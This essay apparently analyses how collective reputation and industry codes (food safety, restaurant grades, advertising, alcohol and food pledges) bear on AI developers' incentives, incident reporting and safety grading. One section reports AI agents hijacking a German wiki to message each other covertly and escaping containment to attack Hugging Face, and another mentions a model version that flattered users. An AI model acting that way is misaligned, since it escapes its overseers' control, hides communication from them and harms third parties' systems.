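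Besides size, minimum quality standards and effective enforcement strongly influenced a group's reputation. Groups that had behaved badly in the past were more likely to be stuck with a bad name, much as in Tirole's model.

In a wine cooperative, growers pool their grapes and share the revenue, so a grower who delivers poor grapes saves the whole cost of growing better ones and may still get the same price per kilo as everyone else. Castriota and Delmastro (2008), in *Individual and Collective Reputation*, studied 581 wineries in north-western Italy, about 5% of them cooperatives. Among wineries that made the same number of bottles, those with more members had worse reputations. They estimated that doubling the number of members was associated with a score about 15% lower in Johnson's guide and about a quarter lower in an Italian guide.

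That result rests on only about thirty cooperatives. The calculation also treats private wineries as cooperatives with one member, so it partly compares cooperatives with private firms rather than large cooperatives with small ones. However, being a cooperative had no significant effect in itself, which suggests that the number of members does matter.

The two guides also judged wineries differently. Growing fewer grapes per hectare usually makes better wine. The Italian guide gave higher scores to wineries that did this, but Johnson's did not. Italy's top official classification raised a winery's score in Johnson's guide but made no clear difference in the Italian guide after controlling for the reputation of the regional name. Castriota and Delmastro think that critics close to a winery can see how it works, while those further away rely more on the label. Most AI users are in the same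 position as the more distant critics.

*Identifying the collective reputation premium* (Castriota, Frumento and Suppressa, 2024) compared wines made entirely from Nebbiolo grapes in the same small part of Piedmont. Some carried the famous name Barolo and others the more general name Langhe. With the wine's quality score, the winery's own reputation and several other factors held constant, the Barolo name raised the price by about 57%, so a bottle that would sell for €20 as a Langhe would sell for about €31 as a Barolo. Roero, a less famous name, was associated with a price about 22% lower than Langhe.

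That premium tempts Barolo producers to cut corners in the way Winfree and McCluskey describe. Producers who share a weak name have little reputation to exploit or protect.

### Firms that sold clean milk

In 2008, Chinese dairy companies were found to have sold milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. Several babies died and tens of thousands of children went to hospital. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) used export records and official inspection reports to measure how far the blame spread.

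Exports by the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the trend for Chinese industry. The effect on the other dairy firms was 64% as large, which taken at face value is a fall of about 54%. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Bai and colleagues call the spillover "sizable" but give no percentage.

Firms that the government had tested and cleared did no better than firms it had not tested. Foreign buyers may have distrusted the Chinese inspectors or never heard the results. Chinese newspapers usually printed a full list of the contaminated firms, while foreign newspapers usually didn't. Bai and colleagues found smaller spillovers in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved. Import bans alone don't explain the losses, because exports to countries that had not banned Chinese dairy products also fell.

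If, as these figures suggest, contaminated firms lost 84% of their exports and clean firms lost 54%, selling clean milk saved a firm 30 percentage points of its exports. If buyers had blamed only the contaminated firms, it would have saved all 84.

A firm that can prevent the scandal by being careful still saves the full 84 points, but the more firms there are, the more likely it is that a rival causes one anyway. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance of causing a scandal in a given year. The chance that at least one of a firm's rivals causes one is 19% in an industry of five firms and 92% in an industry of fifty. Avoiding contamination is then worth, on average, 74% of a firm's exports in the small industry and 34% in the large one. It can't fall below 30%, because buyers still treat guilty firms worse than innocent ones. The calculation assumes that the spillover is equally large in both industries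 and that a second scandal in the same year does no further damage.

New exporters suffered more from the spillover than established ones. A scandal at one AI company could likewise hurt new developers more than established ones, since customers have no track record by which to judge them. Bai and colleagues also found that the structure of the supply chain mattered, especially where separate firms handled different stages of production, as they often do in AI.

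### Restaurant chains and posted grades

Before 1998, inspectors in Los Angeles County gave every restaurant a hygiene score out of 100, but customers rarely saw it. The inspectors could not issue fines, and they closed restaurants only in extreme cases. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurants. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a card with an A, B or C to display in the window.

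Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, used 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants to study what kept kitchens clean before the cards and what changed afterwards. Before the cards, chain branches scored significantly higher than independent restaurants. A customer who has a bad meal at one branch may avoid all the others, so a chain has more to lose.

A chain owns some of its branches, and franchisees, who pay to use its name, own the others. A franchisee who spends less on cleaning keeps the savings, while other branches bear most of the damage to the chain's name. Before the cards, franchised branches scored about one point lower than company-owned ones. At Burger King the gap was 4.89 points, more than the three points inspectors deducted for evidence of cockroaches. After the cards went up, the overall gap became negligible and Burger King's shrank to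 0.1. Jin and Leslie conclude that franchisees had been free-riding, since cleaning presumably cost them about as much as it cost the chain, both before and after the cards.

Scores bunched near the top of the scale after the cards were introduced, which left less room for a gap between any two groups. But the lead of chains over independents fell by only about half, while Burger King's gap almost disappeared, so bunching is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

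Free-riding by franchisees was a small problem compared with what the cards revealed about other restaurants. The average score rose from 76.8 to 89.6. Part of that rise came from a scoring change in July 1997, when inspectors lost the discretion to deduct up to 25 extra points. Jin and Leslie allowed for this and still found a significant improvement. Inspectors may also have become more generous. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, notes that letter grades create a strong incentive to manipulate scores that fall just short of the next grade.

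Customers responded to the cards as well. The Transparency Policy Project reports Jin and Leslie's estimate that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C.

It is much less certain that the cards reduced illness. Jin and Leslie's original study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that they reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. Nearly thirty cities and countries later adopted restaurant grades, often citing that number. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) used many more years of data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Illness then fell across the region, and the original method showed the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not introduced grades. Jin and Leslie defended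 their result in 2019, but the cards do not easily explain why illness also fell in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the hygiene scores.

A market with 24,304 restaurants is far more crowded than any AI market is likely to be, and before the cards only about a quarter of them met the standard for an A. The same inspectors were already visiting the same restaurants, but scores improved once customers could see the results. This suggests that the main weakness was in the chances that people notice poor conduct (n) and can link it to a firm (a), and that both can improve even if the number of firms doesn't fall.

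### California's leafy greens

In September 2006, a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in fresh spinach made about 200 Americans ill and killed at least three. According to the US Department of Agriculture notice *Hearing on Proposed Marketing Agreement No. 970*, the recall was the largest ever for leafy greens. Investigators eventually traced the contaminated bags to one day's production at a single plant. By then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told the whole country to stop eating fresh spinach, so growers with clean fields could not sell theirs either.

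The industry responded with a code, the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement (LGMA), which took effect on 10 February 2007. Its members are "handlers", companies that ship and sell greens from hundreds of farms. Within three years it had over 110 members, which accounted for 99% of California's output (Food Safety News, *LGMA Policing 99 Percent of Market*, 2009). By April 2022 membership had fallen to 86, but these companies still produced over 70% of the country's leafy greens (Perishable News, *CA LGMA Kicks Off 2022 Leafy Greens Season With 86 Members*, 2022). Some companies may have merged, closed or left the code.

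Joining California LGMA is voluntary, but members must accept government audits and comply with all its food safety practices. State inspectors visit several times a season, sometimes unannounced. Most of the board works for member companies, but the state's agriculture department appoints it. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, by contrast, members assessed themselves for about the first fifteen years.

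Inspectors class each breach at one of four levels. A member can correct a minor one, but a flagrant violation that could put unsafe food on the market leads to decertification, which limits where the member can sell. According to Food Safety Magazine, supermarkets and restaurants buy California greens only from companies that have passed the audits, and Canada and Mexico accept imports only from members in good standing. These businesses and authorities act as gatekeepers, meaning that a firm needs them to reach its market and they can refuse it.

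The gatekeepers largely solve the free-rider problem that troubled the chemical code, because a lettuce company that stays out of the LGMA loses most of its customers. That threat probably explains the 99% participation better than public spirit does. The LGMA also shows that a code with more than a hundred members can be strict if somebody outside the industry enforces it.

The LGMA seldom decertifies a member, which is its heaviest penalty. When it did so in one case, its chief executive, Tim York, said it had "been a number of years" since the last time, according to German's *Decertification Action Necessary to Maintain Integrity of California LGMA*. Decertifications could be rare because members fear them and comply, or because inspectors are reluctant to ruin a company.

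### Has the code made greens safer?

The best argument that the LGMA has worked is indirect. Inspectors check specific practices on farms, companies that fail can lose their main customers, and firms in that position usually change what they do. Food Safety News reported that the LGMA was auditing more and issuing more citations by 2009. But a rise in citations could mean that inspectors had become stricter or growers careless, so it is poor evidence of whether the LGMA worked.

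Outbreaks continued. Federal agencies identified 40 outbreaks of this type of *E. coli* between 2009 and 2018 with a confirmed or suspected link to leafy greens, though not all of the greens came from California. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from around Yuma in Arizona, which has an almost identical code, made 210 people ill and killed five. Investigators found the bacterium in an irrigation canal near a large cattle feedlot. The two states' codes then increased the minimum distance between fields and large feedlots from 400 feet to 1,200, which suggests that a grower could have followed the earlier rule and still been too close.

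Counts of outbreaks also depend on how hard people look. Laboratories have become much better at matching the DNA of bacteria from different patients, so they now connect cases that would once have seemed unrelated. Contamination may therefore have fallen while the number of known outbreaks stayed constant. Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Unlike with Responsible Care, researchers have almost no non-members to compare with the LGMA's members, because nearly every California producer joined at about the same time. Comparing outbreaks before and after 2007 would involve small numbers. For example, if the code halved the rate of serious outbreaks from one a year to one every two years, there would still be an 11% chance of five or more in the first five years, and five is the number expected without the code.

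So the code probably changed how farms operate, but nobody can say with much confidence how many illnesses it has prevented. York's members have a similar problem reassuring buyers, since a grower can pass every audit and still sell contaminated lettuce.

### Narrowing the blame

Better tracing has changed which producers suffer when leafy greens make people ill. The table shows what the authorities told the public to avoid in four outbreaks.

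| Outbreak | People known to be ill | What people were to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Spinach, September 2006 | About 200 | All fresh spinach |
| Romaine, spring 2018 | 210 | Romaine from Yuma, although many packages gave no region |
| Romaine, November 2018 | 62 | All romaine |
| Romaine, November 2019 | 167 | Romaine from Salinas, California |

In November 2018, two days before Thanksgiving, the authorities warned people not to eat lettuce from any state. Producers then agreed to print the growing region and harvest date on packages. When the next big outbreak came a year later, the authorities could limit their warning to one region, and shoppers could check the label. Growers elsewhere could keep selling, even though this outbreak made more people ill.

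A label like this reduces the number of growers who share the blame, though it doesn't identify the careless farm. In Winfree and McCluskey's model, this gives each grower more incentive to take care, just as a fall in the number of firms would. Growers in a region also have more reason to watch each other, because their neighbours' mistakes now hurt them more than mistakes in another state do.

The FDA went further in a 2022 rule that covers leafy greens and other high-risk foods. Companies must give each lot a code, keep records as it moves along the supply chain, and normally provide those records within 24 hours of a request. The original deadline was January 2026, but the government has put off enforcement until July 2028. Even good records may not identify a single farm as the source. In the Yuma outbreak, investigators traced the lettuce to many farms, probably because the contaminated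 canal served several of them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some of this applies fairly directly to AI. A supermarket can sell a bag of salad with leaves from several farms under its own brand, much as the travel agency offers its assistant as Penny without showing who developed the model. Foreign buyers who shunned all Chinese milk had difficulty telling which producers were at fault, and a member of the public who hears that "an AI" gave dangerous advice has the same difficulty telling which AI it was.

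Inspection carries over from food to AI much less well. A lettuce farm grows a similar crop each season, and an inspector can test its irrigation water for a bacterium known to be dangerous. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a good record on the last model is weaker evidence about the next. A model's behaviour also depends on what people ask it and which tools it can use, so it may pass every test and still fail when a deployer connects it to a company's files.

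California also had inspectors ready. The first LGMA audits took place in July 2007, five months after the agreement took effect, and Los Angeles had scored restaurants for years before it posted the grades. Institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some leading models, but no existing workforce could visit 85 AI developers several times a year and score them on an agreed list of faults.

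Food and AI also differ in who is harmed. A supermarket that sells contaminated spinach makes its own customers ill, so it has a strong reason to insist on audits. A business that buys access to an image model has no such reason to worry about the stranger in a fake picture, unless it is publicly linked to the scandal.

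## Advertising: codes that cover thousands of firms

Britain's advertising codes apply to anyone who advertises in the country, from supermarket chains to people selling candles on Instagram. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care, they have no membership, so a firm can't avoid them by not joining. But there are too many advertisers to monitor each other, and most have little reason to try, because a garage in Leeds loses nothing directly when a diet-pill seller in London lies.

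### From complaint to ruling

The advertising industry set up the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961. CAP writes the codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether an ad has broken them. CAP's members include trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media owners (the companies that sell advertising space).

Advertisers fund the system through a voluntary levy of 0.1% on advertising space, or £1,000 for every £1 million they spend. A separate body collects the money and does not tell the ASA who has paid, which makes it hard to buy leniency. A firm can free-ride by refusing to pay, but it still has to follow the codes.

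Anyone can complain free of charge. The ASA's staff first check whether the ad may have broken a rule. If the problem is simple, they ask the advertiser to change or withdraw the ad, and close the case if it agrees. Otherwise they ask the advertiser for its defence and evidence, draft a recommendation and send it to the ASA's council, which decides. Two-thirds of the council's members come from outside advertising. Either side can then ask an independent reviewer to look at the decision.

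Few cases get that far. According to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*, the ASA resolved 25,397 cases that year and investigated 3,177 of them, 2,794 informally and 383 formally. It upheld 279 of the formal cases at least in part, about one in ninety of all the cases it resolved. Many of the other resolved cases concerned ads that broke no rule.

The ASA can't fine anyone, but it publishes each formal ruling with the advertiser's name, and the press often reports the more embarrassing ones. If the advertiser ignores the ruling, CAP can ask media owners to refuse its ads and search engines to remove its paid links. As a last resort, the ASA can refer the advertiser to Trading Standards, the local consumer-protection service, which can take it to court. Broadcasters answer to Ofcom, which can fine them or revoke their licences.

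This works with so many advertisers because media owners act as gatekeepers. A company that wants to advertise on television or a billboard has to buy space from one of a fairly small number of sellers, so CAP only has to persuade the sellers. According to ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025*, the two bodies successfully enforced 97% of formal investigations in the first half of 2025, up from 92% a year before.

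### Letting software read the ads

A regulator that relies on complaints misses problems that nobody reports. In 2012 the ASA spent 67% of its resources on complaints and 5% on looking for problems itself. By the end of 2025 the figures were 38% and 45%, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. The ASA's monitoring software collected and scanned nearly 60 million online ads in 2025, using AI to flag those that might break a rule. Human experts review the flagged ads and decide what to do.

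Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 ads that year because of the ASA's work. Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 33,903. These totals, like the number of citations for California's leafy greens, are poor evidence of how well a code works.

Scanning a whole category of ads gives a better idea of compliance. In early 2025 the ASA collected every online alcohol ad its software could capture, nearly 6,000, and found that 96% appeared to follow the rules. But 48% of ads for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, such as not stating the alcohol content clearly.

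The ASA can also change what a whole industry does with a few public rulings. Gordons reports that after the ASA ruled against several airlines over environmental claims, it checked 140,000 ads in April 2024 and found only five that broke the rules. Other airlines could read the rulings and see how the ASA would treat similar claims.

Software like this stops n, the chance that anyone notices a failure, from falling as the number of firms grows. It probably works best on faults visible in the ad itself, such as a missing label. Somebody still has to examine the evidence to find out whether a face cream removes wrinkles.

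### Rivals with a reason to complain

Attribution is rarely a problem in ordinary advertising. An ad that doesn't identify whose product it is selling is useless to the company that paid for it, so a is close to 100%. Rivals also lose sales to a false claim, which gives them a reason to report it.

The main American system relies heavily on those rivals. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit organisation BBB National Programs, rules on whether advertisers can support their claims. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), NAD closed 143 cases in 2025. Competitors had brought 106 of these, NAD had opened 34 itself, and none came from consumers. A competitor knows the product, can test it and can afford lawyers, so it is likely to bring a stronger case than a consumer.

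Taking part is voluntary. If an advertiser refuses, or rejects NAD's recommendation, NAD refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or another agency and reports the ad to online platforms. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025), NAD referred an average of 12 cases a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024. It referred nine in 2024, and in two of those the advertiser then decided to cooperate. The 2025 list marks 12 cases, about 8% of those NAD closed, as "RTG", which apparently means "referred to government".

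The FTC may not act on a referral, but advertisers can't count on that. The agency has published letters about how it resolved more than 100 referrals since 2006. Its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, said in 2025 that it would keep accepting referrals, according to GALA's *Inside NAD 2025*.

Having more competitors can weaken each firm's incentive to complain about a false claim. Suppose the claim costs the advertiser's rivals $1 million in profit, split equally among them, and a complaint costs $50,000 to prepare and is sure to succeed. With four rivals, each loses $250,000, so any of them would gain by complaining. With forty, each loses only $25,000, so none will complain unless several share the cost.

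NAD's caseload fits this. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, which dominate American mobile phone service, faced each other in 15 of the 143 cases, counting follow-ups. They also advertise an enormous amount, so the small number of rivals may not be the only reason for so many disputes between them.

### Sellers and influencers who are hard to pin down

Gatekeepers can block an ad only when someone wants to buy space for it. Of the ads that the ASA got changed or withdrawn in the first half of 2025, 84% were not paid ads but material such as claims on a company's own website, which no media owner can refuse to run. Companies' own sites and social media accounts accounted for 8,475 of the ASA's cases in 2025, more than twice as many as television.

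This is also a problem for the levy, because a firm that promotes itself on its own website buys no advertising space and so pays nothing towards checking its claims. The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, wrote in the 2025 report that the industry and the platforms were working on a "funding challenge".

Small sellers can be hard to identify as well as hard to reach. In 2025 Vesync, which sells Levoit air purifiers, complained to NAD about four companies from Shenzhen, China, that sold replacement filters. NAD apparently referred two cases to government and closed the other two without a ruling. Two of the four companies sold filters under the same brand, Cabiclean, so customers couldn't tell from the name in an ad which company was behind it. BBB National Programs notes that advertisers who don't know NAD have been more likely to refuse to take part. But well-known companies don't always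 cooperate, since one of the cases marked "RTG" was against T-Mobile.

If influencers don't say that a company has paid them to promote a product, their followers on social media can't tell that the post is an ad and have no reason to complain. The ASA's software collected 50,000 pieces of content from 390 British influencers on Instagram and TikTok, and its staff checked a sample of the ads. They found that 57% were properly labelled, 9% had an unclear label and 34% had none.

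The ASA compares the 57% with 35% in 2021, but the earlier study covered only Instagram, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Among the accounts that the ASA had also checked in 2021, the share of properly labelled ads rose from 35% to 49%, according to Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025). Neither figure describes influencers in general, because the sample deliberately included some whom the ASA already had concerns about, according to the ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*.

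The ASA handled 3,047 influencer cases in 2025, 13% fewer than the year before. That fall is not very reassuring, because a third of the ads it checked had no label. The ASA planned a further study of travel influencers in 2026, since travel and fashion had the worst records.

Social media platforms could become the gatekeepers that this part of the market lacks. The ASA has been developing principles under which platforms would help promote and enforce the codes, and RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* predicts that the ASA will ask more of platforms in 2026 as a result.

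### Alcohol codes and who gets to complain

Drinks companies have written codes to keep their marketing away from children. These codes cover far fewer firms than the ASA does, so if the number of firms were the main obstacle, they should work better.

*Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2016) reviewed 96 publications. All 19 studies of a particular code and all 25 other studies of ad content found material that could harm children and adolescents. Young people's exposure to alcohol ads had risen over time even though companies were complying better with exposure limits.

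Both can happen because such limits usually apply to the share of the audience that is under age. Suppose a code bans ads when more than 30% of viewers are children. An ad during a football match with 5 million viewers, 15% of them children, reaches 750,000 children and complies. An ad during a cartoon with 200,000 viewers, 80% of them children, reaches 160,000 children and breaks the code.

Complaints have also done little to enforce the codes. In *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing*, Noel and Babor (2016) reviewed tests in which researchers complained about ads that they or a panel thought broke a code. In Australia in 2004 and 2005, an expert panel chose 14 ads, and the industry's board upheld none of the complaints. In five European countries, young people rated ads for their appeal to the young, and the national committees upheld five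 of 47 complaints about such ads.

Public health researchers may read a code more strictly than intended, so a rejected complaint doesn't prove bias. Denmark's system upheld 37 of 59 complaints from a campaign group. But a report by the Marin Institute, an American group critical of the alcohol industry, suggests that it mattered who complained to the Distilled Spirits Council, the American trade association for spirits. From 2004 to 2007, complaints from inside the industry were 12.7 times more likely to succeed than those from outside. Ads were three times more likely to be found in breach if the advertiser had no representative on the council's board.

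Rivals may have known the code better and chosen stronger cases, but Noel and Babor suspect that companies used some complaints to hurt competitors. Rivals are useful informers when a false claim takes their customers. But an ad that attracts teenagers to vodka may help the whole industry, in which case the firms best placed to report it have little reason to do so.

Online, the codes depended on age checks that often failed. Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues reviewed 14 studies in *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (2023). In one of those studies, from 2014, researchers posing as under-age users could subscribe to the YouTube channels of all 16 alcohol brands they tried. Platforms have changed since then, so such results may be out of date.

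Drinks companies argue that they follow their codes, market only to adults and do better under self-regulation than under law. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations*, a systematic review of these arguments, found evidence against each of them. It is less clear how much the codes' failings affect drinking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* found no sound evidence on whether self-regulation changes how much people drink. The evidence on legal bans is disputed. *Alcohol marketing and advertising evidence review*, written for Scotland, concluded that restrictions can work, but acknowledged that a careful review by Manthey and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject this.

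### Food pledges that a few firms kept

Food companies have made similar promises about advertising to children, and a small number of firms account for most of that market. The American pledge, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, dates from 2006 and had 21 participants in 2024. Participants placed 79% of the food ads that children saw on children's channels in 2021 (Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris, 2023, *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*). The EU Pledge began with similar coverage. *Inverting the pyramid! Extent and quality of food advertised on Austrian television* reports that its 20 members were responsible for at least 80% of food marketing on television in the EU.

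The American companies promised to advertise only "better-for-you" products during children's programmes, or not to advertise during them at all. At first, each company decided for itself what counted as better. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 98% of the companies' ads that children saw on children's programmes in 2009 were for products high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium. Common nutrition limits followed in 2014, and the companies tightened them in 2020. They also widened their definition of a children's programme by lowering the minimum share of children in the audience from 35% to 30%.

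Powell and colleagues used television ratings to estimate how many food ads children saw. The table gives their figures for the average child aged 6 to 11, using the 35% definition throughout.

| Food ads seen per year | 2013 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' ads, all programmes | 2,868 | 462 | −83.9% |
| Other companies' ads, all programmes | 1,992 | 583 | −70.7% |
| Members' ads, children's programmes | 1,293 | 27 | −97.9% |
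| Other companies' ads, children's programmes | 452 | 25 | −94.5% |

Most of this fall probably happened because children watched less television, not because of the pledge. Children under nine spent less than half as much time watching it in 2020 as in 2013. Companies outside the pledge faced the same change, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. If members' ads had fallen only as fast as other companies' did, a child would have seen about 840 of them in 2022 instead of 462. The difference is about 380 ads a year, or a tenth of the total fall. This may overstate the pledge's effect, since members could have moved their advertising online faster than other companies, but the comparison also misses anything the pledge achieved before 2013.

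The nutrition limits seem to have had a clearer effect. On children's programmes, products high in fat, sugar or sodium fell from 94.6% to 51.0% of members' food and drink ads, judged by guidelines that four American government agencies had drafted. For other companies, the share fell only from 89.8% to 79.3%. But by 2022, 95% of the food ads children saw came during other programmes, where the pledge doesn't apply. The share of food ads children saw from companies outside the pledge had also risen, from 41% to 56%.

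Austria's record is similar. Moll, Meidlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria*, recorded 360 hours of television in December 2022, when the EU Pledge and two sets of national recommendations were in place. Of 1,548 food ads, 81.8% were for products that, under the World Health Organization's criteria, should not be marketed to children. Most channels showed no food ads during morning programmes for young children but many in the evening, when plenty of children were still watching.

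Some studies have found that companies that signed a pledge behaved worse than those that didn't. Boyland and colleagues' *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (2022) describes one in which signatories of a Mexican code advertised more ultra-processed food to children on the most popular channels than other companies did. As with Responsible Care, this may be because the worst offenders had the most reason to sign.

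The industry judges its pledge by whether companies keep it. BBB National Programs' *CFBAI and CCAI Publish the 2024 Annual Report on Participant Compliance* reports "excellent compliance" by all 21 participants. About 80% of participants don't advertise to children, according to FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026). In January 2026 the companies updated the pledge for digital media, agreeing to use tools such as audience targeting to keep ads meant for older audiences away from children.

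Much of what children see online may still fall outside the pledge, which covers influencers whom a company pays but not people who show its products without any connection to the company. FoodNavigator cites a study in which three-quarters of children saw branded food on YouTube, partly in influencers' videos.

Britain has replaced voluntary limits with a law, which the ASA helps to enforce. Since January 2026, the law has banned paid online ads for identifiable "less healthy" products, and television ads for them between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m. The television limit applies whoever is watching, so it avoids the problem with audience shares. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, which leaves out the great majority of firms but presumably a smaller share of ads.

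### What the number of firms did and did not prevent

The ASA enforced its codes against identifiable companies that needed to buy advertising space, even though there were many of them. The food and alcohol codes covered few firms, and the American food companies apparently kept their promises. Those codes fell short mostly because companies had promised too little, or because the people judging complaints worked for the industry.

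The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because the ASA measures compliance with codes that the advertising industry wrote, while health researchers judge the food and alcohol codes against what they think would protect children. The ASA's 96% compliance rate for alcohol ads might be much lower by the researchers' standard.

The number of advertisers did matter among influencers and small online sellers. There are too many of them for the ASA or NAD to pursue one by one, and they often have no gatekeeper and little reputation to lose. Bigger rivals don't make up for this by reporting them, since a big company gains little by reporting a seller that takes hardly any of its customers.

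AI developers are well equipped to test each other's models. The leading ones have few rivals, so they could gain customers by exposing a fault that would make people switch from a rival's model. They would gain much less from reporting a model that makes fake intimate images of strangers, and almost nothing from reporting one that only a few hundred people use.

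## What can keep the pressure up in a crowded market

Governments, customers and rival companies can keep AI developers under pressure even in a crowded market. Some measures make failures easier to notice (n) and to trace to a developer (a), and others raise what the developer loses when people trace a failure to it (L). Legal minimum standards require care directly, so they can work on a developer with no reputation to protect.

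### Compulsory incident reports

A developer that discovers a failure has little reason to announce it. Suppose the failure would cost the developer $10 million if it became public, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering it. Keeping quiet then costs $1 million on average, compared with $10 million for disclosure. To remove the incentive to keep quiet, a law has to raise the average cost of silence by at least $9 million. It also has to penalise developers that avoid checking their own records, since they can't disclose failures they haven't found.

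*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, collect reports of accidents and near misses. A reporting system can help companies learn from failures or hold them responsible. Few systems do both, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. People trust American aviation's voluntary system because NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it. The system can offer people who file reports anonymity and some legal protection.

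A system like that could make AI safer, but it would add little to reputational pressure, because the public wouldn't learn whose model had failed. To add more, the reports would have to be public and name the developer.

Under existing laws, incident reports mostly go to governments. According to Wei and Heim, by November 2025 China, the EU, South Korea and California required some incident reports on general-purpose AI. California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state, and it created a hotline for the public. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, so customers won't be able to use them to punish the developers responsible.

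The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, sets the deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that sign the code must also search news reports and incident databases for failures, and give deployers and users a clear way to report them.

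That last duty could help with cases like Penny, the travel agency's assistant, where the developer never saw the conversation. Wei and Heim compare AI to pesticides. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories each know part of what happened in a pesticide incident, and American authorities collect reports from all of them.

### What the German wiki revealed

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to message each other, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission later said that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when.

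TNW points out two gaps in the rules. The code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The second gap is that the reporting duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one it had never released.

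Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents might not fall under the rule. The Commission is now investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same doubt about whether the act covers models that escape during testing.

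The more basic objection is that a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, but fines can give it a reason to look. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. For a developer with an annual turnover of €30 million, the maximum fine is half that turnover, however obscure the developer is. Developers should also be a little less reluctant to report an incident because doing so isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

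The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

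The public still relies heavily on developers to learn whose AI was responsible for an incident. The OECD's entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 21 July, the day OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

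### Grading developers before anything goes wrong

Published safety grades work like the hygiene cards in Los Angeles restaurants. They can show outsiders which companies are careless before that carelessness hurts anyone.

The Future of Life Institute publishes such grades in its AI Safety Index. One edition, which used evidence up to autumn 2025, covered eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (Z.ai). The institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American companies. For the three Chinese companies, it cited national rules that require providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities.

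The institute also surveys developers. Zhipu replied that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. OpenAI replied that it could withdraw models quickly, and cited its withdrawal of the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Millions of people saw that withdrawal, but outsiders can't easily check whether Zhipu held a drill.

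The main weakness of grades that rely on documents and surveys is that a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy, much as a chemical firm could pass an audit by having a management system. Testing the models themselves would be harder to game. Open-weight models are convenient for this because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission.

Software could also extend the grades to many more developers. The grades cover only eight of the 47 developers that the OECD counted in April 2026, but running the same test on the other 39 would probably cost much less than inspecting each company. Advertising regulators already use software to scan millions of ads. However, automated tests would miss failures that appear only when a deployer connects the model to its own files and tools.

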